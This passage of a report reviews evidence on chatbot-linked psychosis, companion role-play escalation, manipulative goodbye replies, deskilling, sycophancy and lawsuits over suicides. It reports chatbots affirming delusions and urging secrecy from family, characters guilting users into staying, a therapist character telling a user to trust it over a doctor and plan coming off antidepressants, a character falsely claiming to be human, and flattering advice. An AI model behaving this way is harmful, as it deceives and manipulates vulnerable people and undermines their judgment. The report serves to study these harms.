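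A case from Denmark has fewer competing explanations. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently encouraged these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. Although he was also under strain, finishing a thesis while both parents and another close relative were seriously ill, he and his doctors believe that the chatbot contributed to his illness. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

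### Cause, trigger or content?

The dispute over these cases is about what would have happened without the chatbot. The chatbot might have caused psychosis in a healthy person, triggered or worsened it in a vulnerable one, or only influenced what the delusions were about in someone who would have become ill anyway.

Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, urge caution because people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* cites patients who felt that social media platforms or smartphones were reading their thoughts. On this view, someone who would once have believed that the television was sending them messages now believes this of ChatGPT. Chatbots would change what delusions are about but not how many people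 have them.

Unlike a television, a chatbot can respond to a user's delusion. A viewer who believes that a newsreader is addressing him has to supply the whole delusion himself, whereas a chatbot can agree with him, name his theory and draft his letter to the government. Pierre and colleagues concluded from their patient's chat logs that the chatbot had played a facilitating or mediating role in her delusions, and was not merely their subject. This is a strong argument that chatbots do more than supply the content of delusions, but it doesn't show that the patient would have stayed well without one.

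Most of the published cases fit the intermediate position best. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, suggest that chatbots may interact with existing vulnerability and shape how psychosis begins or develops, though they make no causal claim. Four of the five cases above involved lost sleep, stimulants, recreational drugs or earlier symptoms. The health-record study described in Aarhus University's *New research* also found mainly worsened delusions in people who were already patients.

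This position is hard to disprove, however, because almost anyone can count as vulnerable. The possible risk factors listed by Pierre and colleagues include caffeine, recent stress and a willingness to suspend disbelief. The Danish man was vulnerable by that standard, as are most students under stress to finish a thesis. The claim that chatbots harm only vulnerable people is not very reassuring if so many people are vulnerable.

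The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people is the weakest of the three. It consists of individual cases like the Danish one and press reports such as the one about Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT every week, some would have a first psychotic episode during a period of heavy use by coincidence. The illness may also cause the heavy use, since a person who is becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and has more ideas to discuss, and a chatbot is available all night. Au Yeung and colleagues add that dramatic cases are more likely to reach journalists and medical journals, while nobody has good data on the intensive users who come to no apparent harm.

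The three positions imply different patterns of psychosis. If chatbots supply only the content of delusions, heavy users should develop psychosis no more often than similar people who don't use them. If chatbots trigger or worsen psychosis, heavy users with known risk factors should have more episodes, or longer ones. If chatbots can cause psychosis by themselves, the increase should also appear in heavy users without those risk factors. Checking this would require records of people's mental health from before their heavy use began, which neither case reports nor donated chat logs provide.

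## How does role-play with a companion character escalate?

Role-play can escalate because a language model continues the story already in its input, and each reply only has to fit the ones before it. In tests, companion characters have produced alarming material within minutes. There is much less evidence that role-play gets steadily worse over weeks, and some findings suggest otherwise.

### How a character works

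A companion character is usually an ordinary language model that receives a description of the character's name, personality and history before the conversation starts, often with some sample dialogue. Users of Character.AI have written more than 10 million characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of the platform's young users. ParentsTogether Action, an American advocacy group, reported in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) that when its researchers published a character, it became available immediately, apparently without a safety review.

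For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of Character.AI for research. They collected 500 popular characters and described each with a list of attributes, a backstory and some typical scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote every character's replies, using the persona description, the chat history and any stored memories that the software selected as relevant.

Users' ratings, such as the hearts on Meta's chatbot, contribute to escalation more slowly, through training. A character that interrupts an exciting scene with a warning probably gets fewer hearts than one that continues the scene.

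### Why a character may not refuse

A safe reply is often out of character. If a villain has threatened his rivals for fifty turns, both the persona description and the chat history make another threat the natural continuation. In the study by Deng and colleagues, characters generally went along with violence and harassment, and often escalated the scene.

However, the same characters rejected sexual requests and hateful remarks without leaving their roles. One deflected a sexual request with a joke. The model may have treated violence differently because violence is common in fiction. Users' moods sometimes dropped after a refusal, which suggests that training on user ratings could make refusals rarer.

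Some models also take up a romantic role without a long build-up. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test of seven models, describes a prompt in which a user declares possessive attachment to an AI persona. Grok 4.1 Fast replied as a devoted lover and did not try to redirect the user.

### A long way in small steps

Suppose a man asks a companion character to play a spymaster, while he plays the new recruit.

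| Day | What the spymaster asks for | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the exits in an imaginary café | Nothing, since this is ordinary fiction |
| 4 | A description of the exits in the café where he had lunch | A real place |
| 9 | An hour in that café, noting who comes in | A real action |
| 15 | Silence about the exercise, because his sister might talk | A secret from a real person |
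| 22 | A missed shift at work, to watch the café all afternoon | A real cost |

The user would probably have laughed if the spymaster character had made its last request on the first day. By day 22, that request is only slightly stranger than the one before it, which he has already agreed to. The model may not have drifted from its persona, since a spymaster in a thriller is expected to raise the stakes.

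A safety check that compares each reply only with the previous one would miss this gradual escalation. If each step adds one point of strangeness, a check that looks for two-point jumps never raises an alarm, even when the total rise is four points. To catch the escalation, the check has to compare day 22 with day 1.

*AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) tested how well 20 language models detect harm in 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The models could be effective at detecting explicit harm but were limited at detecting implicit harm.

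Either the user or the character can escalate a role-play. One of the 16 users whom Deng and colleagues interviewed went to a harsh character to vent, and the exchange grew so hostile that it stayed on the user's mind afterwards. Another complained that characters sometimes became suggestive when the user didn't want it.

### Does role-play get worse over time?

Deng and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They asked 102 people who already used companion characters to chat on the imitation platform for about ten minutes a day for a week, which produced 17,305 exchanges. Moderation software flagged possible harm, and two of the researchers checked the flagged cases. Harassment fell from about 8.0% of exchanges on the first day to 3.8% on the seventh, and violence fell from 11.6% to 8.8%. The novelty of provoking the characters may have worn off.

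The positions of flagged exchanges within each day's chat are no evidence that risk builds up during the chat, although the researchers argue that they are. On average, the first flagged exchange came 13% to 46% of the way through and the last came 51% to 93% of the way through. Flagged exchanges scattered at random would produce a similar pattern. With k of them in a conversation, the first would come on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through and the last k/(k + 1), so two would average 33% and 67%, and five would average 17% and 83%.

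Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, followed relationships for longer. They surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, and 110 of them then began weekly chats with a plain GPT-4.1 chatbot for four weeks. Each session included the earlier chats as context. The researchers report that in the third week, people's ratings of this chatbot began to converge with their ratings of their own companions.

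The weekly figures don't clearly show a bond forming within a month. On a seven-point scale, attachment to the new chatbot was 0.30 points below attachment to the person's own companion in the first week, 0.79 below in the second, 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth, so most of the convergence was a recovery from a dip in the second week. Only 84 people took part in the last week, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The gap in how intimate people's disclosures were narrowed more steadily, from 0.96 points to 0.54, which suggests that people told the new chatbot more personal things as the weeks passed.

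*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the chatbot's side of the same four-week study. When users expressed inner distress, the estimated chance that the chatbot would ask a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The chance that it would set a boundary, push back or refer them to outside help rose by nearly 4 points a week, but very little of the rise was pushback. This shift from questions towards referrals may be a failure of care, but it is not the kind of escalation that happens in a story.

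Chu and colleagues also used donated chats from Replika and Character.AI, after removing role-play disconnected from the user's real identity. That was sensible for a study of personal vulnerability, but as a result the study provides little evidence about long-running fiction.

Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) gives the clearest account of a character changing during a conversation. It describes a small advocacy test that held long chats with five "therapist" characters on Character.AI. Two eventually supported the user's wish to come off antidepressants and gave them a personalised plan for doing it. One of these two encouraged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. The test shows that safeguards can weaken during a long chat, but five characters are too few to show how often this happens.

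### Tests with accounts posing as children

The advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative ran the largest test of role-play with supposed minors. Adult researchers created Character.AI accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15 and talked to 50 characters for about 50 hours in total. They counted 669 harmful replies, or about 13 an hour.

| Category | Harmful replies |
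|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The researchers first held a 15-minute conversation with each character. They dropped those that gave only perfunctory replies and talked to the remaining 26 in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. The rate therefore describes the more talkative characters under some provocation, not a typical child's experience. The report also does not give the total number of replies, so the share that were harmful is unknown.

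Even so, 669 is a very large number given that the testers had told both the company and the character that the accounts belonged to children. Some of the harmful replies came within minutes, so short tests would have found serious faults in this product. The test could not measure escalation over weeks, because each conversation began in a fresh browser window and none of the planned sessions lasted longer than an hour.

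Other tests cover more products, but most focus less on role-play. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that, in a test with 720 responses, eight of ten chatbots helped accounts posing as 13-year-olds plan violent attacks. korabench used 11 apps as a 10- or 15-year-old would and gave them grades from B to E (*we evaluated the ai apps kids use*).

Safeguards against explicit role-play show some sign of progress. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, used more than 4,000 prompts to test ChatGPT before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers. ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role-play held up. Other protections failed, and some performed worse in the new mode, so the institute still rated the risk unacceptable.

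### Replies that make it harder to leave

One way to test whether a companion character respects a user's wishes is to say goodbye to it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps responded to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there.

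In an audit of six companion apps, manipulative replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, so a companion can be built on a language model without this manipulation. The audit does not show that the other companies intended it, since a character whose creator described him as a jealous boyfriend may plead with users only because the model is playing that role.

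To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly assigned each person one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, with the neutral one worded slightly differently, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
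|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as up to 14 times more engagement. That is roughly right for the number of messages, but time spent rose only about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. Much of the extra conversation was also reluctant, as about three-quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people continued, but enjoyment did not.

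Companions kept people in the conversation longest when they hinted that they had one more thing to say, and this did not increase people's desire to quit. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would consider the tactic a success.

These replies appeared after four exchanges, so a short test can easily catch them. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Each participant experienced only one farewell, so the effect on someone who says goodbye to the same character every night for a year is unknown.

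### When a company changes the character

The company that runs a companion character can change its behaviour overnight. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app in 2023, users described reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. Their distress is evidence of attachment but not of earlier harm, and for some users the removal may have been the most harmful part of the experience.

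Fear of such a loss can also draw people further in. Moore and colleagues found that users in delusional spirals designed elaborate rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot and check that it was still the same one in the next session. In response to a *CAREBench* prompt about an AI's discontinuation, the model Kimi answered in character and then helped the user plan a memory system to keep the relationship going.

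Restrictions may also lead some users to switch to other platforms. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that dozens of small chatbot platforms have launched since larger companies came under pressure to tighten their safeguards. The operator of one platform could read every conversation, although the site told users their chats were encrypted.

### Is it only fiction?

Character.AI describes its product as interactive entertainment, and most people who write a murder scene with a fictional villain don't want to commit murder. *How do teens really use AI companions* (The Week, 2026) discusses *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, whose researchers argue that young people used characters in creative and playful ways. They regret that these experiments ended when Character.AI barred under-18s in November 2025.

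The data from Deng and colleagues support this defence. The users with the lowest scores for depression, loneliness and anxiety had the highest share of flagged exchanges, about 24%, compared with 6% to 12% in the three more vulnerable groups. Dark content is therefore a poor sign that someone is in trouble. Some flagged exchanges were not dark at all, such as a superhero's complaint about "fat cats" that was flagged as harassment.

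But the defence covers only what happens inside the story. ParentsTogether Action describes a dermatologist character that gave medical advice to a supposed 13-year-old and then claimed to be a real human. An actor playing a doctor drops the part when someone in the audience needs medical help. The guilt-laden farewells are similar, because a user who says goodbye has to leave the app in real life, whatever happens in the plot.

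### Immersion and confusion

An immersed user may cry when a character dies but still knows that nobody has died, whereas a confused user believes that something in the story is true outside it. Both can feel strong emotion, so it is more useful to look at whether they can step out of the story when asked and whether they make real sacrifices because of what a character has told them. The recruit who misses work to watch a café is making such a sacrifice, though he may still be playing.

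It is often hard to tell from text alone whether a user is role-playing or delusional. Mehta and colleagues told their software to ignore jokes and fiction when it looked for delusional messages. In a check against human judges, about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional did not get that label from most of the judges. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

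In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, one user repeatedly engaged in sexual role-play with a chatbot and asked it for a message that would preserve its personality. The user pasted the message into new conversations to keep the character consistent, and continued to refine it. The chatbot eventually claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built a framework for consciousness.

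Another user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and described the two of them taking revenge together. That reply would fit a revenge drama, but it was dangerous for someone who meant what he wrote.

A lawsuit against Google describes a similar mix of fiction and reality. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the complaint alleges that Gemini called itself a man's "wife" and sent him on a "mission" to rescue a humanoid robot from a warehouse near Miami's airport. Google said that Gemini had referred him to crisis services. The complaint alleges that the chatbot deepened the man's paranoia and delusions, which leaves open how much of his belief came from the story and how much he already held.

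## Does relying on an assistant weaken judgment and skill?

In single-session experiments, people who let an assistant do a task for them tended to learn less from the task, and people who got flattering advice about a quarrel became surer that they were right. There is much less evidence that either effect builds up over months. The clearest sign that skilled people get worse involves medical imaging software rather than chatbots.

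This kind of harm can occur without attachment, delusion or role-play. It can affect people who never treat the assistant as a companion, a group that includes most of the self-described dependent users in Milton and colleagues' survey.

Relying on an assistant can harm a person in three ways. She can lose a skill, like a translator who struggles to start from a blank page after two years of relying on AI drafts. She can fail to acquire a skill, like a student who has never written an essay unaided. Or she can keep her skills but let the assistant make decisions that depend on her own values, such as whether to forgive her brother.

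### Losing a skill

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced software that analyses the video during a colonoscopy and points out possible growths. Doctors then had the software for some examinations but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

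*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the results. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The two groups of patients differed, so the software may not be the cause. However, more of the later patients were men, in whom doctors found adenomas more often. This should have raised the detection rate, which makes the result more convincing. But Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and they may have worked faster in the later months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), which suggests that any additional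 growths doctors missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used such software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

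| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The odds ratio for the experienced doctors was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This range is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as steep as the Polish figure of 0.69, although the two studies counted different growths.

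The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped completely, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians lost little skill because they never relied on the software, which did not improve their results. The less experienced doctors did benefit from it, but they were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden any loss of skill.

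### Never acquiring a skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. They gave a randomly chosen half of the developers a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

Developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01) and were not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI got more practice, since they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

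The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
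| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The instructions to finish as fast as possible also encouraged people to delegate. Still, an assistant's effect on learning seems to depend heavily on what people ask it for.

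Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which need less input from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports this concern, reporting that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials on simpler tasks, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

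The researchers identified a design flaw that probably inflated that gap. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the assistant could solve those problems for people who couldn't. This removed 26% of the unassisted group and only 3% of the assisted one. A second experiment tested everyone's ability beforehand and analysed 585 people. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%, p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Liu and colleagues report that the overall pattern also appeared in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

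Even the smaller gap is notable after a session of about 15 minutes, but it doesn't mean that people forgot how to do fractions, because the unassisted group had just practised on 11 problems of increasing difficulty and seen the correct solution after each mistake. In the assisted group, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so some people may also have seen little reason to try once the assistant was gone.

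A classroom trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem among high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. According to Liu and colleagues, the students later did worse when working alone, but a version designed to act as a tutor partly reduced the harm. But *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) mentions a study of 69 learners aged 10 to 17 in which a code generator did not damage learning.

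### Handing over decisions about values

A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may not lose any skill, but she could still become what *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls "situationally disempowered". A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values.

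In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might falsely convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the forest, which would distort her value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express her position, and she might send it because she is short of time.

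Chat logs rarely reveal what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could have one of these effects. If a man lets a chatbot choose between two apologies, he could be harmed, but he isn't if he would have chosen the same one himself. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action the user had taken because of a false belief.

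They applied this framework to 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models rated the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A conversation might be rated severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief, or if the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

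The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and wellness, about 5% for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

These figures are approximate. The AI ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe. Most of the data also came from the chatbot of one company, Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked.

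Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it immediately. A typical remark was "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them, so regret is a poor measure of this harm.

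Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three effects, and to those in which they had actually adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when the conversation showed that users had made judgments or taken actions that were not true to their values. If a company used these ratings as a training signal, they could encourage disempowering behaviour in the assistant. However, the effect may be weaker in practice. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models to select replies to 360 test prompts, the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially.

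The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, so the new models are unlikely to explain all of it.

Users also raised risky subjects more often, but the rates rose within those subjects too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, users may have had fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the rated ones. The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

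The study also cannot show whether any one person hands over more decisions over the months, because it examined each conversation in isolation. If a man asked Claude every evening for a year what to text his girlfriend, starting a new conversation each time, the ratings might show 365 mild cases even though he no longer writes his own messages.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can test more directly whether an assistant changes someone's judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions an average of 49% more often than people did. It then reports three experiments with 2,405 people.

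In the most realistic of these, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. People who had a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot did not endorse their actions. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma and read a reply. A machine-like tone did not significantly weaken the effects, and it made no significant difference whether people thought the reply came from an AI or a human.

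In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain why participants became less willing to make amends.

Some of the difference may come from criticism in the comparison group. In the imagined dilemmas, people who did not get a flattering reply got one that agreed with the public verdict that they were in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that took no side. In their test with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider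 that person's perspective less. Flattery may therefore do less damage than the first experiments suggest, though the two teams measured slightly different things.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from their chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

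The shift towards the chatbot appeared early and persisted, so it is not a clear case of harm that builds up. Three weeks of flattery also did not reduce people's intellectual humility, their general readiness to accept that they might be wrong. This is some evidence that judgment does not steadily erode, but someone who is humble in general can still be badly wrong about a particular matter, such as their own divorce.

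People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

### From one session to many months

Of the effects described above, only those in the colonoscopy studies were measured over months.

| Effect | Period of use studied |
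|---|---|
| Doctors' detection of growths without AI | 3 months after introduction in Poland; longer in Norway |
| Greater willingness to take personal advice from a sycophantic chatbot | 3 weeks |
| Poorer knowledge of a new programming library | Up to 35 minutes |
| Worse performance on fractions | About 15 minutes |
| Greater certainty of being right in a conflict | One conversation or a single reply |

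Any claim that the last three effects grow with months of use is an extrapolation. They could grow, because a student who misses practice every day falls further behind, but they could also fade overnight or shrink as people learn to ask for hints instead of answers. Liu and colleagues mention a study by Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework, which suggests that at least some effects on learning persist after the session ends.

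In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that existing data cannot settle whether AI erodes skills across a population. Companies' usage records show what people do with AI, but not whether they could do it alone. Experiments test that ability, but only in narrow settings. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of skill, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

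### When delegation is sensible

One objection to these concerns is that people have always handed tasks to tools and been better off for it. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division. Sharma and colleagues accept this argument and say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, because the lost skill was not essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on their values.

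Delegation can make sense even when it does weaken a skill. The colonoscopy figures give a rough example. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 points. The Polish study found a loss of 6 points in examinations without the software. If both figures held in the same clinic, and it used the software in a share s of its examinations, the overall change in the detection rate would be

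8s − 6(1 − s)

percentage points. This is positive whenever s is above about 43%, so a clinic that nearly always used the software would come out ahead. But the gain is uncertain. Zhou's own hospital found no significant benefit from such software, and Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that doctors in the trials did worse without it partly because they had become used to it. Where the software brings no benefit, even a small loss of skill is too high a price.

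The argument for delegation is weaker when the user has to check the work. A driver usually notices when GPS has led her to the wrong town, but a developer who never learned the library may not notice a fault in the assistant's code. Anthropic similarly argues that people still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI as coding becomes more automated. The argument for delegation is also weaker for learners, who may need the skill they are skipping in order to learn the next one.

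Delegating a personal decision raises a further problem, because the right answer depends partly on what the person cares about. An assistant can help her work that out, and Sharma and colleagues do not regard deferring to advice as harmful in itself. But she can't check its advice about her marriage, for example, as she could check a sum, and unlike a calculator, the assistant may be telling her what she wants to hear.

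People also don't reliably choose the adviser with the best judgment. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or challenging one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

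## What do the lawsuits over suicides and breakdowns show?

The lawsuits describe in unusual detail how a user's conversations and distress changed together over months. They do not show that chatbots caused the deaths and breakdowns, because the main cases have settled or are still pending.

An allegation is what one side claims, an admission is what the other side concedes, and a finding is what a judge or jury decides after weighing the evidence. When a company asks a court to dismiss a case early on, the judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim, so the ruling is not a finding that they are true.

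### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google.

Her complaint says that Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, about ten months before he died. It alleges that he became withdrawn within a couple of months and later quit his school basketball team. It also alleges that he exchanged romantic and sexual messages with characters and told one of them about suicidal thoughts. In his last exchange with that character, he allegedly wrote that he would "come home" to her, and the character urged him to do so. Software that judges one message at a time would probably not flag that reply, because it is dangerous only in light of the earlier conversations.

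Character.AI denied responsibility and said that Sewell had rewritten some of the characters' replies to make them more explicit, which the app allowed. If so, some lines under a character's name in the log did not come from the model.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, stresses that Google and the founders remained defendants. Conway did not find that any of them had caused Sewell's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The settlement is not an admission of liability, and it means no jury will weigh Garcia's evidence.

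### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes court papers in which the company blames high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and dealings with regulators.

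A company's bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against it. People who say the product harmed them have to submit a claim, and secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid first. Families who have already received settlement money are therefore much better placed than those still waiting for payment or yet to sue.

Claimants may have little money to share. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reported a planned sale of some assets to Disney for $20 million. Insurance may add to that amount. The bankruptcy's pause on lawsuits does not normally protect other defendants, so claimants may still be able to pursue Google or the founders.

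States can usually keep enforcing consumer-protection law against a bankrupt company, although they can't collect damages outside the bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice in which a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy. Users' chats are particularly difficult to handle because a buyer might want them as an asset and claimants might need them as evidence.

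### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

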